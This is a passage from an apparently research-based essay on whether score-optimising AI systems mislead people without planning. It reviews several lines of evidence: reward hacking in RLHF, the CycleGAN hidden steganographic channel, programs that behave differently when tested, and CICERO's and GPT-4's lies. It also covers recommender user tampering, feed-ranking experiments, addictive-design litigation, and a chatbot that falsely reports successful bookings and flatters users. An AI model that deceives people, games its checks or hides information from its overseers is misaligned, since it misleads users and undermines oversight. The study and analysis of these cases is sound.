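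The narrow version of the argument requires only that the systems' outputs mislead people. A mayor with false crime figures makes the same bad decisions whether or not the software intended to mislead anyone. Requiring intent in the sense of Carroll, Chan and colleagues would also make the third premise contradict the fourth, that none of the harm needs planning. Intent does affect how hard the problem is to fix, because a system that plans to mislead people can look for another way to do it when they block the first. A system without plans stays blocked until further training happens to produce another way.

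Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of it use four ideas: an incentive to influence people, intent, harm, and *covertness*, meaning that people don't know how the system is trying to change them. Covertness is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether a system changed them may prompt them to say yes. An incentive is easier to establish, since it exists whenever influencing people raises the system's reward in training. A system may still not act on an incentive, for example because it has too little data.

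### Judges who make mistakes

Two years before he wrote *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano helped develop a way to train programs on goals that are hard to write down, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A program called the reward predictor learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip that people choose. The robot's controller is then trained to earn high predicted scores, because it needs far more practice than anyone could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the controller's interactions with its simulated world.

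OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The hand's score depended on the approval of people who compared clips filmed from that one camera. A well-placed hand looked the same to them as a real grasp, so both earned approval, and putting a hand in front of a camera is presumably easier to learn. The controller had no information about the people it misled, as Park and colleagues point out, so it could not have planned to fool them.

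Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training stopped the controller from exploiting weaknesses in the reward predictor. This works when people recognise bad behaviour that the predictor rewards, because the predictor learns from their corrections. With the robot hand, people were wrong too, so each new comparison could confirm the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. Researchers can always check where an object is in a simulation, but a manager reading a report on customer satisfaction may have nothing to check it against.

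The judge can also be a formula. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained two neural networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, one to turn photographs into maps and the other to turn maps into photographs. Training rewarded them for producing images that other networks classified as realistic, and for recovering the original image after converting it and then converting it back. The second reward was meant to force the map to represent what was in the photograph.

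An ordinary map doesn't contain enough detail to fully restore the original photograph, since many photographs with different roof colours or trees correspond to the same map. Yet the networks restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the roof was plain grey on the map. The first network had stored the missing details in tiny variations of brightness across the map, and the second had learned to read them. Chu and colleagues made these variations visible by increasing the map's contrast. Adding noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, did almost as much damage to the restored photograph as far stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction.

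The successful round trip would have misled anyone who took it as proof that the visible map contained the information. But this is a borderline case of deception, like the short-staffed front desk, because the score would have been the same even if everyone had known about the hidden pattern. It is better evidence that concealment doesn't require a plan, since the hidden channel developed because training adjusted both networks to raise a score and the channel raised it.

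Park and colleagues describe an even simpler experiment with self-copying programs. Researchers used a test to eliminate variants that copied themselves too fast. Variants evolved that copied slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time, misleading the researchers about which ones were fast. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to deceive emissions tests in much the same way, but in this experiment the test itself selected the programs that could pass it. This is strong evidence that deception can arise without planning, though the programs were far simpler than anything a company would use to run a feed or a police roster.

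### Games in which misleading pays

A judge who makes no mistakes can still lack information, and many games reward players for exploiting this. In 2017, a team at Facebook, now Meta, trained programs to negotiate with people over how to divide a set of items. Each program's score was the value of the items it ended up with. Park and colleagues recount that a program learned to mislead its human partner by feigning interest in items it didn't need, so that it could later pretend to compromise by giving them up. The team had not designed this behaviour.

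Bluffing in poker follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and a player with a hopeless hand bets another 100. If the opponent folds, the player wins 100, and if the opponent calls, the player loses 100. The bet makes money on average if opponents fold more than half the time. A program that only counts chips can learn to bluff without representing what anybody believes. Pluribus, a program that Meta and Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2019, got five professional players to fold by betting heavily without the best cards. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, learned to send troops to one place as a distraction while attacking elsewhere.

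These cases show that training a system to maximize a score can lead it to deceive, even if it was built for one task. They provide less evidence for the third premise, because poker players expect bluffs and a bluff hides nothing from the people who decide whether to keep the program. The negotiation program is closer to ordinary commerce. A company that used one to buy supplies might never learn how the program got its prices, and might not object if it found out.

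Meta's CICERO, from 2022, is the best-known case because its makers tried to prevent deception. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then attack one another. Meta trained it on a "truthful" subset of its data, and trained it to send messages that matched its planned moves. Meta described CICERO as largely honest.

Park and colleagues went through the game transcripts and found that CICERO did deceive other players. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In other games it broke agreements that were no longer useful to it. Matching its messages to the moves it expected to make would not prevent this, because the best move can change after a promise. CICERO also told another player,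 after a ten-minute outage, that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That lie may have helped it in the game, because a player who believed CICERO was a human with a girlfriend had more reason to trust it.

The transcripts are selected examples, so they don't show how often CICERO lied. CICERO was a narrow system, but it matched its messages to moves it expected to make later, so it is poor evidence that a system can deceive without planning.

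Soon after these programs, general language models deceived people and won similar games without being built to do so. Park and colleagues report a 2023 test using a scenario in which a burglar asks which room holds the more expensive of two items. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98 percent of the time. In another test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The evaluators had given it some hints but had not suggested lying.

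A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), concludes that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when outside conditions trigger it. A collection of cases can't establish that deception is inevitable. If capability matters as much as the survey implies, the newer findings give more reason to worry about general systems than about narrow systems such as price setters and feed rankers.

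### Users who can change

A feed ranker can raise its score by finding posts that a user already likes, or by changing what the user likes. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) argued that a sufficiently sophisticated ranker could learn to manipulate its users. Whether manipulation would raise its score depends mainly on how far into the future the score counts users' responses.

Suppose a feed shows two political posts to a reader who leans left. The reader clicks on a left-wing post with probability 0.40 and on a right-wing post with probability 0.10. Suppose also that seeing a right-wing post annoys the reader so much that the chance of a click on a left-wing post afterwards rises to 0.75. The expected numbers of clicks are:

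| Posts shown | First post | Second post | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left, then left | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right, then left | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Left, then right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Right, then right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A system that learns only from the click on each post will start with the left-wing one, because 0.40 is more than 0.10. A system that learns from total clicks will start with the right-wing post, giving up 0.30 of a click now to gain 0.35 later, unless it weights a later click at less than about 86 percent of an immediate one. In longer sessions, a much smaller effect on each later click is enough. If the feed shows 30 posts, the same loss of 0.30 is recovered when the first post raises the chance of a click on each of the other 29 by slightly more than one percentage point.

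The starting probabilities come from a simulation in which opinions shift more gradually. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, had a program choose 30 posts for each simulated reader from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The program used Q-learning, like the pricing programs that learned to overcharge. For each reader, it recorded only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of them the reader had clicked.

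With left-leaning readers, the recommender spent much of the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-leaning readers. Centrists' opinions didn't respond to its choices, and it showed them what they already preferred. Kasirzadeh and Evans call its treatment of left- and right-leaning readers *user tampering*. By their test, a recommender exploits tampering if it makes choices that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

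Kasirzadeh and Evans built the annoyance effect into the simulated readers, so the simulation shows only that a simple learner can find such an effect if there is one. They also tried a crude rule that showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. This rule earned about as many clicks as tampering. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing many clicks.

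*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of score directly, again with simulated users. The system that learned from long-term engagement achieved 7.49 on the paper's engagement scale, and the one that learned from each step achieved 5.71. On a measure of how well the chosen items would have suited users' initial preferences, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the step-by-step system scored 1.99.

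The step-by-step system also moved users in the same direction, though much less. Showing people things can change them even when the system isn't rewarded for changing them. This is the kind of by-product Christiano had in mind when he compared Facebook's feed to a toaster. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose a setting where some preferences made users more predictable and hence more profitable, so we can't assume the gap between the two systems would be the same size with real people.

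### A newsfeed that learns to look unbiased

Armstrong, who disputed Hanson's view of agency losses, also co-wrote *An Increasingly Manipulative Newsfeed* (2019), a post about how such a system might develop. It responds to a debate between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might cooperate while it is weak and pursue its own values once nobody can stop it. Goertzel replied that faking human values is harder than acquiring them. Armstrong and his co-author restate Goertzel's reply as the claim that a badly designed AI would give itself away before it became able to deceive.

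The newsfeed is a possible counterexample. A company accused of manipulation promises to show only unbiased stories. It lets readers label each story "biased" or "unbiased" and trains a system on the labels. The system learns to maximise the number of stories that readers call unbiased, but readers have biases. From the start, training rewards the system for appearing fair, so it may never do anything that reveals the deception.

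One commenter doubted that a classifier would become manipulative if it were trained on a fixed set of articles that people had already labelled, then used to label new ones. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs this way doesn't start manipulating people into agreeing with its future labels. Another participant replied that training on fixed labels would probably fail, because perceived bias depends so much on human psychology, but that a system trained by trial and error on readers' reactions would become manipulative. The first commenter then asked why trial and error should succeed at something that training on fixed labels could not learn.

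Whether a system can gain by influencing people depends on whether its outputs affect its later score. The objection is right about a classifier trained on labels that people supplied beforehand, because nothing the classifier produces can change those labels. In the post's example, however, the labels keep coming from people who read the feed. If Monday's stories change what readers regard as unbiased, they also change Friday's labels, and a system that learns from both days can gain by choosing Monday's stories for their effect on Friday's labels.

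However, a judge's mistakes can still lead to deception when the labels are fixed. If the company used the classifier to fill the feed with stories that readers would probably call unbiased, the feed would favour slanted stories that readers tend to mistake for unbiased ones. This would mislead readers without changing them.

### Hidden incentives and proposed remedies

A system that learns only from immediate clicks can still affect later clicks through its outputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, say that an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were not there. They wanted to know what causes a learner to start acting on a hidden incentive.

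In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between two moves. "Cooperate" lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point, while "defect" changes neither reward. Every step also deducts half a point, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. But a program that counts only its current reward should always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

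The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train together and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Each learner still learned only from its present reward. But learners that happened to cooperate had better results when compared, so the copying spread cooperation, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Even without copying, a Q-learning program that gave no weight to future rewards kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its last one, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before.

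Cooperation is harmless here, but in a news feed the investment could be changing the user. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and by a larger amount. Among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, those trained this way changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

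Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for months and keep the one people use most. Each ranker may learn only from clicks, but the company's choice among rankers reflects their effects on users over the whole test. This supports Christiano's view that A/B testing comes much closer to steering than a feed ranker does on its own. It also makes the third premise easier to reconcile with the fourth, because neither the ranker nor the people running the test have to plan to change users.

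Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. Scoring each click separately only hides it, and so has the weakness that Krueger and colleagues found. The remedy Krueger and colleagues propose, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This removed most of the cooperation in the simple tests, but didn't work well in the simulated recommender.

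Another proposal is to model a user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts, rather than for the user's actual engagement. The system then gains no reward by changing the user's preferences. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep showing them too little political content, because the model would be out of date.

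Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead penalise changes in users' preferences. They estimate how preferences would have developed under a random feed, and reward the system for choosing items that also suit those preferences and the user's original ones. The long-term system's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but its score by the original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The method still worked well when the researchers trained the system on a model of users learned from past choices. However, a random feed is only a rough stand-in for having no feed, and the penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. In this simulation, a company using the method would also lose about 30 percent of the engagement it is trying to increase.

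Sahbane and colleagues compare two remedies for deception in games. The first trains a player as if its signals could not affect the other player's decision. In the war game, this produces an honest army. In a second game, where a player scores only by informing the other, the player learns nothing useful, because the method removes honest influence along with deception. The second remedy, *shielding*, tests each new strategy during training and rejects it if it is deceptive. This produces the best honest strategy in both games, but it needs an honest strategy to start from and must check every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

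## What engagement-ranked feeds have done to their users

The simulated readers in the recommender studies changed their opinions because researchers had programmed them to. Real feeds have been running since the 2010s, and researchers have tested several of them on thousands of people. The results differ greatly depending on whether the tests measure what users see, feel, believe or do.

### How a feed is ranked

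A platform's owners want advertising revenue and returning users, but those aims don't help a program choose which post to show someone at a given moment. Engagement is a more useful measure for that choice because the program gets feedback on every post it shows. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the usual method in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

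A fast, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A second program, trained on past behaviour, estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on or reshare each candidate, mainly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight its engineers chose and adds up the results for each post. The user sees the posts roughly in order of their totals, with adjustments such as limiting how many come from one account.

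The weights matter a lot. When Facebook introduced a new formula in 2018, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, and comments were in the same category as reshares. In 2020 the company cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. Suppose two equally close friends each post something, and the program estimates these probabilities (invented here, with the weight of a comment kept at 30 throughout):

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score if all weights are 1 | Score with 2018 weights | Score after the 2020 cut |
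|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0.09 | 1.25 | 0.68 |

The photo would get more than twice as many reactions, but the political post ranks first under both of Facebook's formulas. After the cut, it ranks first almost entirely because of comments.

Engineers choose between versions of the formula by A/B testing, for example by comparing how many users open the app each day under the new version and the old one. Predictions of what an individual will engage with remain poor. Narayanan reports that people engage with less than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. He thinks that people aren't very predictable, and that ranking is powerful in the aggregate because it finds posts that will appeal to a great many users.

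### Russell's claim and Shah's doubts

In a well-known argument from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, claimed that a system built to maximise clicks learns to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, as well as showing them what they like. In his view, people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system pushes its users towards the extremes.

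The simulations of preference manipulation showed that a simple program can find such a strategy if its users respond in the right way. Rohin Shah thought that most people who worried about this had not checked whether real users respond that way. In 2021 he reviewed the most widely read arguments against recommender systems and found them unconvincing. He agreed that the systems operate on a huge scale, but argued that many of the supposed problems predated them. He also argued that campaigners treated every change a company made as proof that they had been right, when the company might only have given in to public pressure.

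Shah put little trust in armchair theories about technology used by billions of people, and said that the data he had seen did not favour this one. He concluded that nobody knew whether feeds were harmful. He was more persuaded by another theory, that people now see the worst behaviour of their political opponents drawn from hundreds of millions of people instead of thousands, and misjudge how common it is. That could happen on a platform without ranking, although a formula that favours angry posts would make the behaviour people see even worse.

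If Russell is right, people who use a ranked feed should drift away from the centre on both sides, and their behaviour should become easier to predict. Several experiments have looked for the drift, but none of those described below measured predictability.

### Angrier tweets, and readers who didn't want them

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

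The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. If the ratings followed a bell curve, that would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile. They were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile towards one political side or the other. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

Ranking changed readers' feelings less than it changed the content they saw. The ranked tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations and slightly happier, by 0.12. Readers also felt worse about the opposing political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and better about their own, by 0.08.

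For each tweet, the participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So for political tweets, the proxy rose while the thing it stood for fell, as the argument's first premise predicts. For tweets overall, both rose, though the second only slightly.

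Asking people what they want may not be a complete remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because the new feed had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better, since half the tweets in this small pool were ones Twitter had picked for engagement.

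The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. They reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, and such feelings can fade within hours, so the study does not show any change in their beliefs.

### Switching the ranking off

The largest experiments on beliefs found almost no effect from ranked feeds. For three months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed and left others with the ranked one. The experiments had 23,391 participants on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, and Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023.

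People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet their political attitudes did not measurably change, and neither did their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Two related experiments on Facebook also lasted three months. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some users, and Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation or political opinions, though people who saw no reshared posts knew less about recent news.

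Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta made emergency changes around the election that reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, so the comparison was with a feed that had less misinformation than usual. This is a fair objection to the findings about untrustworthy sources, but the changes would have had to be large to mask the feed's usual effect in samples of more than 20,000 people.

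Research on YouTube also counts against the popular theory that its recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues trained bots on the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then watched what the real person had watched next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos. Milli and colleagues note that other studies found viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such videos.

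In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website built to resemble YouTube. The site offered real videos, and the researchers altered real recommendations so that some people got balanced suggestions and others got ones slanted to one side. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about policy. But the exposure was short, and the researchers acknowledged that experiments of a practical size can miss small effects.

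### Switching it on

All the Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who had been using ranked ones for years. If a ranked feed changes people mainly when they first start using it, taking it away later may do nothing. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this by turning the ranked feed on for some users and off for others.

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Researchers paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters of them already used the ranked feed. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

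| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects in the left-hand column are distinguishable from zero, and an index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

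The asymmetry probably arose because X's ranking showed people more posts by political activists during the seven weeks, and some of them began to follow conservative activists. Those accounts would then stay in their feeds even without the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched. A Facebook user who had followed a dozen activists by 2019 would likewise have kept seeing them in 2020, whichever feed the researchers assigned.

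Another possible reason is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest in ways that nobody measured. They were older and better educated. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for the known differences, but they could not rule out an effect from unmeasured differences.

The finding also fits Russell's claim badly. His mechanism should push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. On X, views moved in one direction, Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, and Democrats' views hardly changed. The experiment also can't show that the pursuit of engagement was responsible. The ranked posts had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as the chronological ones, so X was clearly favouring popular posts. But it was also showing posts from news organisations 58 percent less often, and the ranking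 could have reflected the political preferences of Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk owned it, which makes deliberate bias a less complete explanation.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues showed in 2025 that the order of posts can affect polarisation. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a browser extension to re-rank their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved these up for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Piccardi and colleagues described this as comparable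 to about three years of change in the United States as a whole.

Dislike did not increase when Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's whole ranking system for seven weeks, even though Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit found that ranking for engagement increases hostile posts, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts increase dislike. Perhaps the ranking system added too few hostile posts to have that effect. It also added a good deal of entertainment, whereas Piccardi's extension changed only the hostile posts.

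On the evidence so far, engagement ranking has a moderate effect on what people see and a somewhat smaller effect on how they feel while reading. It can also change what they think about current issues, at least on one platform. Nobody has shown that it makes people extreme in general, so Shah was right that people were more confident of this than the data justified. But the 2023 null results that seemed to settle the matter are weaker evidence than they looked, because they came only from switching ranking off.

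There is even less evidence about how these feeds affect what people do offline. In one experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The experiment also could not isolate the effect of ranking, because giving up Facebook removes friends, groups and advertisements too.

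### Effects that experiments can miss

The long-run effect depends on whether the effect of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks would keep growing. If it grew at the same rate, it would reach about 0.9 after a year, which would be a large change in the politics of X's users. If it levelled off once people had found some new accounts to follow, it would stay near 0.12.

Figures from X hint that the ranked feed's effect on political opinions levels off over time. Among people who were using the ranked feed before the study and stayed on it, 23.4 percent considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2 percent of those who had just switched to it. On Ukraine's president, the two groups were almost identical, at 41.0 and 40.9 percent. If the effect built up year after year, the percentages should have been much higher among the long-term users. This evidence is only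 suggestive, because the two groups were different kinds of people to begin with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper loyalties such as political identity may need much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

Effects on a whole population are harder to detect, because an experiment compares people who live in the same society. Suppose ranked feeds reward politicians for insulting one another, and this lowers trust in politics by 5 points for everyone, including people who have never opened the app. Suppose also that using a ranked feed lowers a person's trust by 1 more point. A perfect experiment would compare a fall of 6 points among people using the ranked feed with a fall of 5 in the control group, and would measure an effect of 1 point.

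The example is plausible. According to Narayanan, American politicians learned to be less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention. He also quotes a former social media producer who said their team deliberately posted divisive material to get comments. A company's A/B tests also miss this kind of harm, because if a feed damages democracy, it does so for the control group too, and users in both groups are equally likely to leave.

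Slow effects on individuals are at least measurable in principle. Facebook once ran a year-long test and found that more notifications increased people's engagement at first but reduced it in the end. Such long tests are rare because engineers make many other changes in the meantime and don't want to wait.

Researchers can sometimes compare whole communities instead of individuals, which lets them include the effects people have on each other. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri and colleagues found in 2022 that students' mental health got worse after it reached their college. Facebook had no ranked feed of the modern kind at the time, so this is not evidence that engagement ranking is harmful. Some of the harm people blame on ranking may come from social media itself.

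### Replacing one proxy with another

Platforms have noticed that their proxies go wrong, and have changed them several times. Until 2012, YouTube favoured videos that people were likely to click on. Users soon saw rows of misleading or sexualised thumbnails, so YouTube switched to favouring videos that people were likely to spend longer watching. A video with a misleading thumbnail gains little on that measure if the viewer leaves after ten seconds.

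Watch time was an imperfect measure of what viewers valued too, because people watch things they later wish they hadn't. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, explained in 2021 that the company had begun asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued". Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a program on the answers it had to predict how other viewers would respond.

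This turns feedback that is hard to collect into feedback that is easy to collect. It narrows the gap between training feedback and deployment feedback that Ngo found reassuring, though in this case the result is probably good for viewers. But the ranking now depends on predicting how people would rate a single video in a survey shortly after watching it. Such ratings can miss a viewer who gives five stars to each of forty videos but later regrets spending the evening on them.

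Facebook's experience was worse. In 2018 it introduced a formula called "meaningful social interactions" to show people more from friends and family and less from companies and news organisations. By 2019, its staff had found that posts that spread widely were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The formula's high weight on reshares was probably a cause, because it further promoted posts that were already spreading. In 2020 the company cut that weight but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this change also backfired, since divisive posts attract comments, but says only further internal documents could confirm it.

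Facebook later surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a program to recognise the bad ones. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be bad. The first version of the program reduced objectionable posts, but people opened the app a little less often, so Facebook used a weaker version to protect engagement.

Shah's warning about reading too much into company changes applies less here. A redesign announced after bad publicity is weak evidence, but Facebook's staff recorded these findings in internal documents, which former employee Frances Haugen later leaked. The findings are still only one company's measurements of posts on its own platform. They show that the formula promoted bad material, but not how this affected the people who read it.

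### Addictive design in court

In 2026, American courts began to decide whether such products had injured particular people. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction* reports that the jurors voted 10 to 2 on every count and awarded $6 million, 70 percent of it from Meta. They considered infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendations design defects. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued that nobody can trace a teenager's mental health to a single app. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

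New Mexico won judgments totalling $942 million over Meta's protection of minors, and a court ordered the company to add age checks and time limits (CBS News, *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*). On 26 August, a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the changes Meta accepted for children's accounts, including a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on displays of "like" counts.

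These cases are weaker evidence for the narrow argument than the sums suggest. Ranking was only one of four features in the Los Angeles verdict, and infinite scroll would keep people on a chronological feed too. A jury's decision about one woman is little evidence about the average user, and the Oakland trial ended in a settlement before the jury decided anything. Most importantly, the plaintiffs argued that executives had designed the products to be addictive, and the Los Angeles jurors agreed that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". To that extent, people did the planning, whereas the fourth premise requires harm that nobody planned.

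The European Union has come closer to regulating the proxy itself. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates (Article 34) and to mitigate them effectively (Article 35). On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommendations could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, and in early September its spokesperson said that Meta had still offered nothing that would allow the Commission to close the case (Eunews, 2026).

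The Commission's notice of 6 November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, concerned only the ranking. Someone who watches a few videos about sadness, isolation or weight loss gets more of them, and the Commission believes that repeated exposure can make existing illnesses worse. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but its ranking gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want to see less of. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the changes the Commission has in mind include relying more on users' stated preferences and no longer using viewing time as a signal. TikTok rejects the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

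The legal question is whether TikTok assessed and reduced a risk, so even a final decision against it would not establish how many people its feed has made ill. The proposed remedy is close to what Milli and colleagues tried on Twitter, where it made feeds less angry but more one-sided. It would be harder to apply on TikTok because people there mostly just swipe, and a ranking that ignored watch time would have to rely on buttons that few of them press.

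## Language models trained on approval, sales and votes

Training a language model to win approval, sales or votes can change what it writes, whereas a feed ranker only chooses among posts that people have written. Researchers have trained language models this way and checked their output for false and harmful claims, and the results bear on the third premise.

These systems are narrow only in that developers tune each one towards a single score. The underlying model has general abilities, as do the language models that set prices. If the model starts to mislead people, that is good evidence that the score rewards misleading them, but poor evidence that a simple pricing program would find the same methods or that misleading people required no planning.

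### Users who are easily led

Companies have mostly trained chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators, but users' own ratings cost nothing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on those ratings instead. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

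In one kind of conversation, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through, or questioned whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another kind of conversation, users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave good ratings for encouragement, and the chatbot learned to provide it. When users asked about politics, it came to agree strongly with whatever they believed, however extreme.

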